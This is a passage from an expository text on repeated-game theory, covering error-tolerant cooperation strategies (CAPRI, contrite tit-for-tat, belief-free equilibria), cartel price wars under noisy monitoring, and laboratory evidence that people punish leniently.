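| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | **D** | C | C | C |
| Bob | C | C | D | C | C |
| Ann's rule | 1 | slip | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob's rule | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Now suppose that Ann uses CAPRI and Bob starts defecting in round 4 and never stops.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
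|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | C | D | D | D |
| Bob | C | D | D | D | D |
| Ann's rule | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Bob exploits Ann once, and both then earn 1 point a round. If Ann later cooperates by mistake, rule 4 makes her cooperate once more before she goes back to defecting, so Bob earns 10 points more than she does. At an error rate of 1 percent, he earns about 0.1 points a round more than Ann, and this gap shrinks toward zero as errors become rarer.

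#### Why it takes three rounds

With only two rounds of memory, Ann would have to cooperate whenever she had defected on Bob and he had then defected on her, because her own mistake followed by his punishment looks the same. She would also have to cooperate after the reverse exchange, in which he slipped and she punished him. Bob could take advantage of both rules by repeating the sequence defect, defect, cooperate. He would exploit her twice and let her retaliate once, averaging 3.33 points per round to her 1.67. With a third round of memory, she can check whether mutual cooperation came before the exchange and defect if it did not.

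#### Competing with other strategies

Murase and Baek tested CAPRI in simulated populations where the other strategies reacted only to the opponent's last move. The standard setting had 50 players, a benefit of cooperation three times its cost, and errors in one move out of 1,000. Without CAPRI, strategies that are never outperformed by their opponent, called rivals, did best in small populations, when the benefit of cooperation was small relative to its cost, or when errors were common. More generous strategies did best otherwise. When CAPRI was available, it dominated under almost all conditions. It also beat TFT-ATFT when both were present, partly because it earns more from unconditional cooperators. If a CAPRI player defects by mistake and the other player doesn't punish her, she defects in almost every round from then on.

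That habit has a cost. CAPRI cannot tell an unconditional cooperator from a partner who chose to overlook one mistake, so it exploits both.

Murase and Baek also prove that no single mutant can replace a population of friendly rivals more easily than by chance, whatever the population size or the benefit of cooperation. Two mutants in succession can still do it. A strategy that defects only after mutual defection can spread by luck in a CAPRI population, because CAPRI earns no more than it does, and win-stay lose-shift can then displace that strategy.

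CAPRI must also appear in a population before it can spread. In the simulations, 1 percent of newcomers used it, far more than a random draw would produce. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) simulates populations that search among strategies with three-round memories. When everyone interacted with everyone else, friendly rivals played a minor role, because it was usually enough to be either a partner or a rival. When the population was divided into groups, friendly rivals became dominant, and cooperation came close to its maximum even at benefits too low to support it in an undivided population. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) had identified friendly rivals as promising candidates in divided populations because no mutant can do better than chance against them there, just as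 in undivided ones.

### Larger groups

In a group of three, if Bob defects after Charlie has defected, Ann may not be able to tell whether Bob is attacking or punishing. A friendly rival in a group of n players needs at least n rounds of memory. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Murase and Baek (2021) constructed one, CAPRI-n, that uses 2n − 1 rounds.

Each player counts how many times each player has defected since the last round in which everyone cooperated. Those with the most defections cooperate while the others defect until the counts are equal, and then everyone cooperates. A single slip therefore leads to one round of punishment, whatever the size of the group. If nobody remembers a round of full cooperation, players defect until all but one of them cooperate in the same round. They also defect if the counts over their whole memory differ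 by n or more, which limits how far anyone can get ahead.

The strategy can repair up to n − 1 mistakes. In the slowest case, a new mistake comes every second round, just as the previous one has been repaired, so players need to look back 2(n − 1) + 1 rounds to see the last round of full cooperation. With n mistakes close together, the group can collapse into full defection. It escapes only if n − 1 players cooperate by mistake in the same round, which happens with probability of about nεⁿ⁻¹. The last two columns show the resulting average wait before it escapes.

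| Group size | Rounds of memory | Full cooperation at ε = 0.0001 | Wait to escape full defection, ε = 0.0001 | Wait to escape full defection, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 99.9% | 5,000 rounds | 50 rounds |
| 3 | 5 | 99.7% | 33 million rounds | 3,300 rounds |
| 4 | 7 | 97.8% | 250 billion rounds | 250,000 rounds |

Larger groups rarely collapse because collapse takes more mistakes, but a group of four that does collapse will not recover on any human timescale. Efficiency is defined over endless play, so CAPRI-n can be efficient without returning to cooperation in any useful length of time. Rarer errors make recovery slower but collapse much less likely. At a fixed error rate, the number of ways to collapse probably grows faster with group size than the number of ways to recover, and Murase and Baek point out that this could limit how large a cooperating group can be.

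In three-player simulations with moderate benefits and population sizes, CAPRI-3 outcompeted the strategies that remember only one round. The proof that no mutant can beat chance does not extend to three players, but none of 5 million random mutants with the same memory length beat chance.

### Partners with longer memories

Friendly-rival strategies depend on both players' past moves. Glynatsi and colleagues studied strategies that react only to the other player's last n moves, and worked out which of them are partners, meaning that they never defect first and that a player who faces one can do no better than cooperate. Their analysis assumes no discounting or errors.

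If Ann looks only at Bob's last n moves, we can check whether her strategy is a partner without comparing it with every possible opponent. Bob can do as well as possible with a deterministic strategy that depends only on his own last n moves, which leaves 16 opponents to check when n = 2 and at most 256 when n = 3. In the donation game, most of these checks are redundant. For n = 2, it is enough to check an opponent who always defects and one who alternates between cooperating and defecting.

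Suppose Bob alternates between cooperating and defecting. Over two rounds he loses c once and gains b whenever Ann cooperates. If p and q are her probabilities of cooperating after the two mixed histories, his expected payoff is (p + q)b − c, while cooperating twice would give him 2(b − c). Alternating therefore earns him no more than cooperating if the average of p and q is at most 1 − c/(2b). Always defecting earns him no more than cooperating if Ann cooperates with probability at most 1 − c/b after two defections.

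If Ann remembers the last n rounds and only counts Bob's defections, she can cooperate with probability up to 1 − (k/n)(c/b) after k defections, for any n. With b = 3, c = 1 and a three-round memory, that is 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. A longer memory lets her respond more mildly to a single slip without giving Bob any reason to defect.

Such a partner can still lose badly to an opponent who always defects. At the maximum forgiveness in this example, the defector earns 2 points a round, as much as a cooperator would. Ann loses 2/3 of a point every round for as long as the game lasts, whereas a CAPRI player would lose 1 point in total.

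In Glynatsi and colleagues' simulated populations, cooperation was common only when partner strategies were common. Longer memory increased cooperation, and the increase was much larger when players could respond to the order of moves than when they could only count them. The strategies that evolved punished recent defections more than older ones, although the equilibrium conditions for two-round memory treat both alike. Random mutation rarely produces a player who cooperates with certainty, and among players who cooperate 99 percent of the time, those who punish immediately are harder to invade.

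### When does memory help?

Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, prove that equilibrium strategies with one round of memory can sustain full cooperation in every two-player social dilemma if the players are likely enough to meet again. For games where a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the proof uses equalizers, which fix the opponent's payoff whatever the opponent does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no errors, their formula requires a continuation probability of at least 1/2, the same as for grim trigger. If players also respond to how a partner treated others, the threshold in a population of ten falls to 0.1, although errors in observing those encounters can reverse this advantage.

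Equalizers do not punish deviators, so other strategies can drift in. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, measured this weakness in a donation game with a third, moderately cooperative action by exposing equilibria of each type to 100,000 random mutants. Equalizers were invaded most often, and equilibria in which players settle on a single action were the most robust. In the evolutionary simulations, players settled on the moderate action when full cooperation brought little extra benefit, and on full cooperation when it brought more.

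Errors and the length of the relationship also determine how much memory helps cooperation. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, calculate how large the benefit-to-cost ratio must be for cooperation to prevail in a network when selection is weak. In a network where a one-shot game would need a ratio of 10, endless play without errors needs only 3.4 with non-random strategies that react to the other player's last move, and about 1.9 with those that react to both players' last moves.

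With any errors, the first group loses its advantage and the requirement goes back to 10. The second group keeps an advantage only while errors are rare. Longer memories lower the requirement further in long games, but short games have too little history for this to help. Sun and colleagues also find that non-random strategies generally support cooperation better than random ones.

These results do not show that evolution will find the best long-memory strategies. All-or-none strategies, for example, can sustain cooperation at lower benefits when they remember more rounds. But even with three rounds of memory, there are too many strategies to search systematically, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes it as unclear whether evolution would reach those that work at low benefits.

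### What the protection costs

The extra memory is a small part of the disadvantage. TFT-ATFT uses no more memory than two-round mutual punishment and earns about as much against a copy of itself. The table's column for permanent defectors does not account for errors.

| Strategy | What players keep track of | Average payoff against a copy, ε = 0.01 | What a permanent defector averages | Subgame perfect? |
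|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual punishment, K = 2 | Two rounds | 2.91 | 2.33 | Yes, if δ ≥ 0.618 |
| TFT-ATFT | Two rounds | 2.91 | 1 | No |
| CAPRI | Three rounds | 2.86 | 1 | No |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Both players' standing | 2.98 | 1 | Yes, if δ ≥ 2/3 |

CAPRI recovers from a single slip as fast as contrite tit-for-tat, but earns the least of the four in the long run. If either player slips again within the next three rounds, rule 5 applies and both defect until someone cooperates by mistake, which takes about 50 rounds at an error rate of 1 percent. This matters less in shorter relationships, because a second slip so soon after the first is unlikely. At δ = 0.9, each slip lowers a CAPRI player's payoff by about 1.8 points on average, compared with 3.9 under two rounds of mutual punishment.

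The last column shows a more serious problem. Suppose two CAPRI players have been defecting for three rounds. Under the strategy, both keep defecting, but if Ann deliberately cooperates once, rule 4 returns both to cooperation in the next round. At δ = 0.9, cooperating once is worth 27 points to her, compared with 10 for continuing to defect. TFT-ATFT has the same flaw. Both strategies are Nash equilibria in the limit of rare errors, but at any positive error rate a player does better by ending such deadlocks on purpose.

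Defensibility requires Ann to refuse to cooperate after three rounds of mutual defection. If she cooperated then and otherwise followed CAPRI, a permanent defector could exploit her in two rounds out of five. The defector would average 2.6 points, still less than the 3 from cooperating, so Ann needs the refusal to avoid falling behind Bob but not to deter him. In larger groups, one player cannot end the deadlock alone, so the temptation disappears but the deadlock lasts far longer.

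After three rounds of mutual defection, CAPRI players no longer remember who started it, so neither is obliged to cooperate first. Contrite players always know who did, because a player's bad standing lasts until the penance is done. They can therefore require the offender to cooperate first without exposing the victim to exploitation. This gives them credible punishment, quick recovery and protection against a permanent defector, as long as both players agree on who is in bad standing.

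## What if the players disagree about what happened?

Players can agree on who is in bad standing only if they saw the same moves. Often they see only an unreliable sign of each other's behaviour, such as a fall in the market price. If both see the same sign, they can at least start and end a punishment together. If each sees only a private sign, one player may punish a defection that the other knows never happened.

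### Price wars that nobody caused

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that choose their output in secret. The market price depends on total output and random demand, and each firm sees only the price and its own output. A low price may mean that a rival overproduced or that demand was low.

The firms agree on a trigger price and hold back output while the price stays above it. If the price falls below the trigger, all of them go back to the output of the one-round equilibrium for a fixed number of periods, and then hold back again. The firms start this mutual punishment in response to a bad signal instead of a deviation.

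In equilibrium no firm cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, even though every firm knows that its rivals haven't cheated. The firms fight because cheating would become profitable in normal times if low prices went unpunished. The threat of a price war is credible because the war only repeats the one-round equilibrium.

In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars are part of how a stable cartel works. Economists had often read them as failed attempts to form a cartel, and some concluded that regulators need not intervene. In Green and Porter's example, the price falls below the trigger with probability 0.025 each week and a war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year and the firms spend a fifth of their time in one. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. The evidence for temporary wars is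 weaker in the laboratory, where *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* found that permanent price wars described behaviour better.

#### Choosing the trigger and the length

Suppose Ann and Bob play the running example but see a shared score instead of each other's moves. The score averages 10 if both cooperate and 9 if one defects, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A score below the trigger starts K rounds of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again.

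Let f be the chance of a war when both cooperate and h the chance when one defects. A defector gains 2 points now and raises the chance of a war by h − f. With our payoffs, the war is long enough to deter if

1 − δ^K ≥ (1 − δ)/(δ(h − 2f)).

The table applies this condition at δ = 0.99.

| Trigger | Chance of a war if both cooperate (f) | Chance if one defects (h) | Shortest war that deters | Average payoff |
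|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15.9% | 50% | 6 rounds | 2.04 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 10 rounds | 2.65 |
| 7 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 70 rounds | 2.87 |
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.13% | None | – |

A lower trigger starts fewer wars by accident, but it also detects defection less often, so each war has to last longer. With a trigger of 6, even an endless war would not deter defection. The best trigger here is about 6.7, with wars that last about 400 rounds but start by accident only about once in 2,000 cooperative rounds. Short punishments are therefore not always best when the signal is noisy, because players can also limit the damage by punishing only on strong evidence.

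Firms also choose how much output to hold back. Green and Porter report that the best cartel gives up some profit in normal times. Holding back less reduces the temptation to cheat, so price wars can be rarer and shorter.

#### Why some loss remains

Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, uses a simpler signal that is either good or bad. It is good with probability p if both players cooperate and with a lower probability q if one defects. Let L be the present value of what a player loses after a bad signal. Defecting gains T − R and raises the chance of a bad signal by p − q, so deterrence requires L to be at least (T − R)/(p − q). Players who always cooperate still get a bad signal with probability 1 − p. If both always make the same move, the most that each can average is therefore

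R − (T − R)(1 − p)/(p − q).

With our payoffs, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this is 2.5. It does not depend on the discount factor, because patience changes how long a punishment must last to take away L points but not how large L has to be. Punishment has to last a whole number of rounds, so the players average slightly less than this limit. At δ = 0.9 they need five rounds of punishment and average 2.46. As δ approaches 1 they need four and average 2.43. Endless punishment gives an average of 2.05 at δ = 0.9 and 1.18 at δ = 0.99.

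How close the players' payoffs can get to 3 depends on how much more likely the bad signal becomes when someone defects. With the normally distributed score, a very low score is almost proof of a defection, so increasingly patient players can use ever lower triggers and get as close to 3 as they like. With only two possible signals, the bad signal is the strongest evidence of a defection they can get.

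#### Signals that identify the offender

Mutual punishment lowers both players' payoffs, whereas penance gives the victim some of what the offender loses. But if the players see only a single good-or-bad signal, a bad signal is equally strong evidence against both of them. If Ann did penance after every bad signal, Bob would profit from bad signals and have even more reason to defect.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) shows that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation if the public signal makes it possible to distinguish one player's deviations from the other's. For two players with two moves each, the condition as stated in Levin's *Repeated Games II* (2006) requires at least three possible signals.

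Wolitzky's example gives each player a separate signal and lets them pay each other. With our payoffs, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a player whose signal is bad pays the other 5 points. A player who defects gains 2 points but loses 2 on average, because the chance of paying rises from 10 to 50 percent, so a payment slightly above 5 deters defection. The payments cancel out over time, and each player averages the full 3 points. Players make the payments because refusing leads to permanent defection, which is a sufficient threat when δ is above about 0.71.

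Without money, exact efficiency is generally impossible. Levin explains that to average exactly 3 points each, the players would have to keep cooperating after every signal. But then a bad signal would have no consequences, and both would defect.

### When each player has a private impression

Suppose the players see each other's moves directly but sometimes misread them. Ann and Bob have been cooperating, and in round 3 Ann sees Bob's cooperation as a defection. Boerlijst and colleagues trace what happens after such an error under contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift.

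| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat: Ann | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Contrite tit-for-tat: Bob | C | C (Ann sees D) | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift: Ann | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Win-stay lose-shift: Bob | C | C (Ann sees D) | C | D | C | C |

Contrite Ann thinks Bob is in bad standing, so she defects in round 4 and considers this justified. Bob thinks both were in good standing, so he takes her move as an offence and punishes it in round 5. Ann believes he did his penance in round 4, so she sees his punishment as a second offence. They disagree about who owes penance, and their later moves never resolve the disagreement. They average 2.5 points a round until another error occurs.

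Under win-stay lose-shift, Ann mistakenly retaliates in round 4 while the other player cooperates, and both see the mismatch. Both therefore defect in round 5 and cooperate in round 6. They don't need to agree on who started it, or even that anything happened in round 3.

Two rounds of punishment also work, but only under the restart rule. Ann defects in round 4, both defect in rounds 5 and 6, and both cooperate again from round 7. Under a fixed clock, Ann starts counting a round before Bob does, so she returns to cooperation while he is still punishing her. She treats his defection as a new offence, and they repeat the same three rounds indefinitely, averaging 2 points each per round. The restart rule prevents this by synchronizing their counts.

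Boerlijst and colleagues obtain the same recovery with Prudent Pavlov, a variant of win-stay lose-shift. Its players resume cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection, and they label their own defections to track the stage they have reached. The strategy is evolutionarily stable when δ is above 0.618, the threshold for two rounds of mutual punishment.

#### Why punish a defection that probably never happened?

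Quick recovery doesn't make the punishment worth carrying out. Suppose both players use the two-round restart rule at δ = 0.9, and Ann sees Bob defect. She knows his strategy, so she knows that either he defected by mistake or she misread his move.

If Bob really defected, he will defect again in the next round, and she would lose 2.62 points by cooperating then, because that would restart the punishment. If she misread him, he will cooperate, and she would lose 1.42 points by retaliating, because that would start a punishment. Retaliating is therefore better for her only if she thinks there is at least a 35 percent chance that the defection was real. When misperceptions are more than about 1.8 times as common as trembles, she does better to overlook what she saw. But if Bob expects her to overlook it, he can defect on purpose.

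Correlated impressions reduce this problem. According to *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller 2017), equilibria that use a bounded memory of public signals survive with private signals if the players' signals almost always agree. When the players' errors are independent, Ann can infer little from her own impression about what Bob thinks happened.

### Belief-free equilibria

Ely and Välimäki's *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999) avoids the problem by making each player's beliefs about the other's impressions irrelevant. Bob randomises so that Ann earns the same whether she cooperates or defects, whatever he has seen, and she does the same for him. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, by Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, develops the general theory and credits Piccione with discovering this class of strategies.

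The table gives one such strategy for the running example at δ = 0.9. Bob cooperates in the first round, and after that his choice depends only on the previous round.

| Bob's last move | What he saw Ann do | Chance that he cooperates, no errors | Chance that he cooperates, 5% perception errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 1 | 1 |
| C | D | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| D | C | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| D | D | 0.33 | 0.30 |

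With 5 percent errors, Ann's expected total is 28.9 points if Bob is about to cooperate and 23.9 if he is about to defect. Bob's strategy is an equalizer, which means that neither total depends on what Ann does, so she is willing to use the strategy too. A misperception can start a spell of defection, but play gradually returns to cooperation because each player cooperates with a probability of at least 30 percent after any history.

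If each player misperceives moves with probability η, two users of this kind of strategy average 3 − 2η/(1 − 2η) points. That is 2.98 points at an error rate of 1 percent and 2.89 at 5 percent. This average equals Wolitzky's limit for a public signal with p = 1 − η and q = η, and the loss disappears as perception becomes accurate. Ely and Välimäki prove more generally that patient players with accurate enough private signals can reach any payoffs the folk theorem allows.

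#### What is wrong with indifference

Every probability of cooperating earns Bob the same payoff, so he has no reason to choose 0.51 after one history and 0.30 after another. Game theorists often justify such randomising by assuming that each player's payoffs shift slightly from round to round for private reasons, such as mood. The player then has a definite preference each round but looks random to others.

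Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris tested this justification in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2008) by adding a small, independent payoff shock for each player in every round. They asked whether Ely and Välimäki's one-round-memory strategies are limits of equilibria in the game with shocks. For almost all distributions of the shocks, they are not, if players in that game also remember only one round. The shocks have to make players cooperate with different probabilities after different histories, which is possible only if the history changes the players' incentives in just the right way. Players with unlimited memory can arrange this, so the objection applies to the simple strategies, not to randomising in general.

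Heller objects that permanent defectors would take over a population that uses the strategy. At a 5 percent error rate, always defecting earns 28.9 points against the strategy, exactly as much as the strategy earns against itself. But against a permanent defector, another defector earns 10 points, while a player who uses the strategy earns only about 5.3. Defectors therefore do strictly better as soon as there are any of them.

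Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless its players play a one-round equilibrium in every round. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, all other belief-free equilibria fail even a much weaker test, which requires only that no chain of successive invasions leads from the equilibrium to a stable strategy. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, also find that a small share of players committed to fixed behaviour is enough to break belief-free cooperation when players meet a new partner each round and know a little about that partner's past.

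Uncertainty about patience makes cooperation even harder to sustain. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* shows that only mutual defection survives in the prisoner's dilemma if the players' errors are independent and a strategy has to remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. Heller leaves open whether some other mechanism could make cooperation stable when private errors are independent. This matters for antitrust law, because if no such mechanism exists, firms that see only their own sales would need to communicate to collude. Players who can report what they saw have stable cooperative equilibria, at least by a weaker standard of stability that lets other strategies do equally well.

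### Asking a third party

Arbitration tit-for-tat (2021) has players rely on a public verdict instead of their private impressions. It tracks standing as contrite tit-for-tat does, but a player who sees an unjustified defection asks a third party whether it happened. The accused falls into bad standing if the arbitrator confirms the defection, and otherwise the accuser does. Because both players accept the verdict, one of them does penance and cooperation resumes, even if the arbitrator was wrong.

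In this model, a player who means to cooperate sometimes defects without noticing, while the partner sees the actual move. The strategy is an equilibrium after every history, with strict incentives, as long as the arbitrator is accurate enough to deter defection and to make it worthwhile to ask for a ruling.

Take a donation game with benefit b and cost c. If Bob asks for a ruling and wins, he keeps c in the next round because he may defect while Ann does penance. If he loses, he gives up the benefit b she would have provided. When errors are rare, asking is better than letting the matter drop if the arbitrator is right with probability at least b/(b + c), which is 75 percent at b = 3 and c = 1. A larger benefit raises the required accuracy because the accuser then loses more from a wrong verdict. A coin toss would also give the players a shared verdict, but its 50 percent accuracy is always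 too low because b is greater than c.

When errors are frequent, deterring defection becomes the harder requirement. At b/c = 3, a strategy that defects without provocation fails against arbitration tit-for-tat if errors are rare and the arbitrator is slightly better than chance. If half of all attempts at cooperation go wrong, an arbitrator with 90 percent accuracy is enough. When the strategy was proposed, nobody had measured real rates of misperception, although experiments typically impose error rates of 12.5 to 15 percent. The equilibrium depends on a community that knows its members well enough to judge, as among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana, who settle disputes over sharing food by talking as a group until they agree.

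### Testing before punishing

Players without an arbitrator can wait for more evidence. In *Test-then-Punish*, they agree on how often each will make each move, and because those moves are random, a single one proves little. They keep cooperating until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is following the agreement, and then punish for ever. The same idea fits players who always mean to cooperate but tremble at a known rate. The test has to meet two conditions:

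- **Few false alarms.** If everyone follows the agreement, the chance that anyone is ever punished, over the whole infinite game, is at most a small number γ.
- **Detection in finite time.** If a player departs from the agreed frequencies by more than a small amount, the test catches it within a finite number of rounds on average.

A test that meets both conditions gives each player at least 1 − γ of the agreed payoff. The longer detection takes, the more patient the players must be, because a deviator profits until detected.

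One such test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each round multiplies the score by the probability of the player's latest move, as estimated from their past record, divided by the probability of that move under the agreement. Suppose there are two players, the agreement allows defection in 10 percent of rounds, and γ is 5 percent, so punishment begins when a score reaches 40. If a player defects half the time, their score reaches 40 about seven rounds after their record has become informative. If they defect in 20 percent of rounds, it takes about 83 rounds.

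The guarantee covers only deviators who keep to one fixed frequency. A player could build up a long honest record and then exploit it, since the test combines new evidence with the whole past. The alternative is to test the moves in separate batches of rounds and discard earlier batches. This protects against every kind of deviation and gives an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium outside rare histories. But each batch can raise a false alarm. If the chance is 1 percent per batch, innocent players start a permanent punishment after 100 batches on average. A punishment of limited length, as in Green and Porter's price wars, would let them recover, but *Test-then-Punish* analyses only permanent punishment.

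Both versions also assume the players see the same moves. If Ann's and Bob's records contained different errors, her test could reject while his did not, and they would again disagree about whether a punishment was due.

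## Do people punish briefly and then forgive?

When moves can go wrong, people in laboratory experiments often let a first defection pass. Economists call this leniency and distinguish it from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after punishing. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, while a player who overlooks two defections and then defects forever is lenient but not forgiving. Mutual punishment never lets a first defection pass, and contrite tit-for-tat answers every unjustified defection at once.

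### An experiment with trembling moves

The most detailed evidence comes from Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. At Harvard, 384 volunteers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a new partner for each game. After every round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as much, depending on the treatment. The computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, except in two further treatments with the fourfold benefit, where the probability was 1/16 or zero. Players saw their partners' moves after any reversal, not the intended moves, and knew when the computer had reversed their own.

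Experimenters can see subjects' moves but not their strategies, so Fudenberg and colleagues drew up a list of 20 strategies from theory and from what subjects wrote about their own play. They assumed that each subject used one strategy throughout the last four games and sometimes departed from it by mistake, in addition to the computer's reversals. They then estimated the share of subjects using each strategy by finding the shares that make the observed moves most probable. The estimated rate of these mistakes by subjects is 9 to 12 percent. In tests on simulated players with known strategies, the method recovered the shares well, though it can miss strategies that fewer than 5 percent of players use.

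The table gives the estimates for two benefit-to-cost ratios. Earnings are the expected points per game against the estimated population.

| Strategy | Punishes after | Then defects for | Share, ratio 2 | Earnings, ratio 2 | Share, ratio 4 | Earnings, ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Never | – | 3% | 6.92 | 6% | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 defection | 1 round | 6% | 8.71 | 7% | 29.01 |
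| Two tits for a tat | 1 defection | 2 rounds | 7% | 8.59 | 3% | 27.08 |
| Grim trigger | 1 defection | Ever | 7% | 8.40 | 4% | 23.99 |
| Tit for two tats | 2 in a row | 1 round | 0 | 8.69 | 20% | 29.67 |
| Tit for three tats | 3 in a row | 1 round | 3% | 8.44 | 9% | 29.56 |
| Two tits for two tats | 2 in a row | 2 rounds | 11% | 8.89 | 12% | 29.62 |
| Lenient grim, two rounds | 2 in a row | Ever | 18% | 9.03 | 5% | 27.90 |
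| Lenient grim, three rounds | 3 in a row | Ever | 28% | 9.02 | 11% | 29.23 |
| Always defect | – | – | 17% | 8.53 | 23% | 21.04 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 defection | Until moves match | 0 | 6.34 | 0 | 25.36 |

Lenient strategies, including always-cooperate, make up 60 to 63 percent of play at ratios of 2 and above but only 18 percent at 1.5. The share of forgiving strategies rises more gradually, from about 30 percent at 1.5 and 2 to 44 percent at 2.5 and 57 percent at 4. The raw moves are consistent with these shares. At ratios of 2 and above, about two-thirds of players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection. Players who had started to punish returned to cooperation in the next round only 18 percent of the time at a ratio of 2, and about a third of the time at 2.5 and 4.

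Where cooperation was common, at benefit-to-cost ratios of 2 and above, the highest-earning strategy that people actually used was lenient. At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting earned the most. Yet at a ratio of 4, almost a quarter of the subjects always defected, and they earned about 30 percent less than the best cooperators. Many of them hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn how much it could earn them.

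### Simpler play without errors

People are less patient with defectors when every move is deliberate. In the error-free treatment, 42 percent kept cooperating after a first defection, compared with 77 percent at an error rate of 1/16 and 66 percent at 1/8.

Earlier experiments without errors are consistent with this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 games each, with a continuation probability of 1/2 or 3/4 and three different rewards for cooperating. First-round cooperation averaged 10 percent in the least favourable treatment, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, and 85 percent in the most favourable. With the lowest reward and a continuation probability of 3/4, only a quarter of first moves were cooperative, even though cooperation is an equilibrium in that treatment.

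When Fudenberg and colleagues applied their list of strategies to error-free experiments, strategies that look back at most one round accounted for 76 percent of play, against 33 percent in experiments with errors. Lenient strategies accounted for 13 percent, against 57 percent. Part of this gap may come from the data, because when neither player defects, there is no response to defection to observe. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this problem by having subjects specify their strategies. Always-defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger made up the majority. Neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger, the two cooperative strategies in this group, combines credible deterrence with recovery from mistakes.

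### Do people choose the shortest punishment that deters?

The length condition, adjusted for trembles, gives a prediction for each of the four treatments with an error rate of 1/8. The table compares the shortest fixed-length mutual punishment that deters defection with the punishments that the cooperative strategies in the estimates use.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Shortest mutual punishment that deters | One round | Two rounds | Endless |
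|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 25% | 6% | 26% |
| 2 | 4 rounds | 9% | 18% | 53% |
| 2.5 | 2 rounds | 31% | 13% | 37% |
| 4 | 1 round | 36% | 15% | 20% |

At ratios of 2 and above, people punish for less time as cooperation becomes more valuable, as the theory predicts, but they don't use the mutual punishments it describes. The strategy of two rounds of mutual defection followed by automatic cooperation has an estimated share of zero in every treatment. Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4, but its estimated share there is also zero, and it would have earned less than every cooperative strategy in use except grim trigger. Subjects don't seem to see mutual defection as a signal to start cooperating again.

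The list includes no punishments longer than two rounds except endless ones, so a player who punished for four rounds would probably count as grim. Even with a longer list, four-round and endless punishment would be hard to tell apart, because an observer needs five more rounds after a defection to see a four-round punishment end, and only about half of all games last that long. The 53 percent at a ratio of 2 may therefore include some people who punish for about the theoretically recommended number of rounds.

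Penance does better than mutual punishment in theory and in the data. Fudenberg and colleagues treat permanent defection as the only equilibrium at a ratio of 1.5, but by Bigoni and colleagues' thresholds, contrite tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium there, although grim trigger is not. One round of penance is therefore enough to sustain cooperation in all four treatments, though the list of 20 strategies did not include it.

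A later experiment at the University of Nottingham included a similar strategy, "apologetic" tit-for-tat, which accepts one retaliation after its own accidental defection. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) kept the same continuation probability and error rate, and used benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5 and 2. In the treatments without messages, apologetic tit-for-tat was the most common cooperative strategy, at 19 percent for the lower ratio and 33 percent for the higher one. Always defecting was still more common, at 63 and 44 percent.

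### Why let the first defection pass?

Many subjects wrote that they had attributed the first defection to error, which is a reasonable inference if the partner has already cooperated. Suppose 23 percent of partners always defect, as at a ratio of 4, and the rest mean to cooperate. A partner who defects in the first round has a 68 percent chance of being a permanent defector. That chance falls to 23 percent if the partner cooperates once before defecting, and to 4 percent if the partner cooperates twice.

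This explains why retaliation lowers a player's payoff, but not what stops a partner from defecting on purpose and passing it off as an accident. Part of the deterrent is the risk of further errors. Suppose two players both defect forever after two consecutive rounds that contain a defection. Without errors, either could defect in the first round and go unpunished, but with errors, a slip in the next round would trigger permanent defection. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that at a ratio of 4, this lenient version of grim trigger is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3 and 28 percent, but not without errors.

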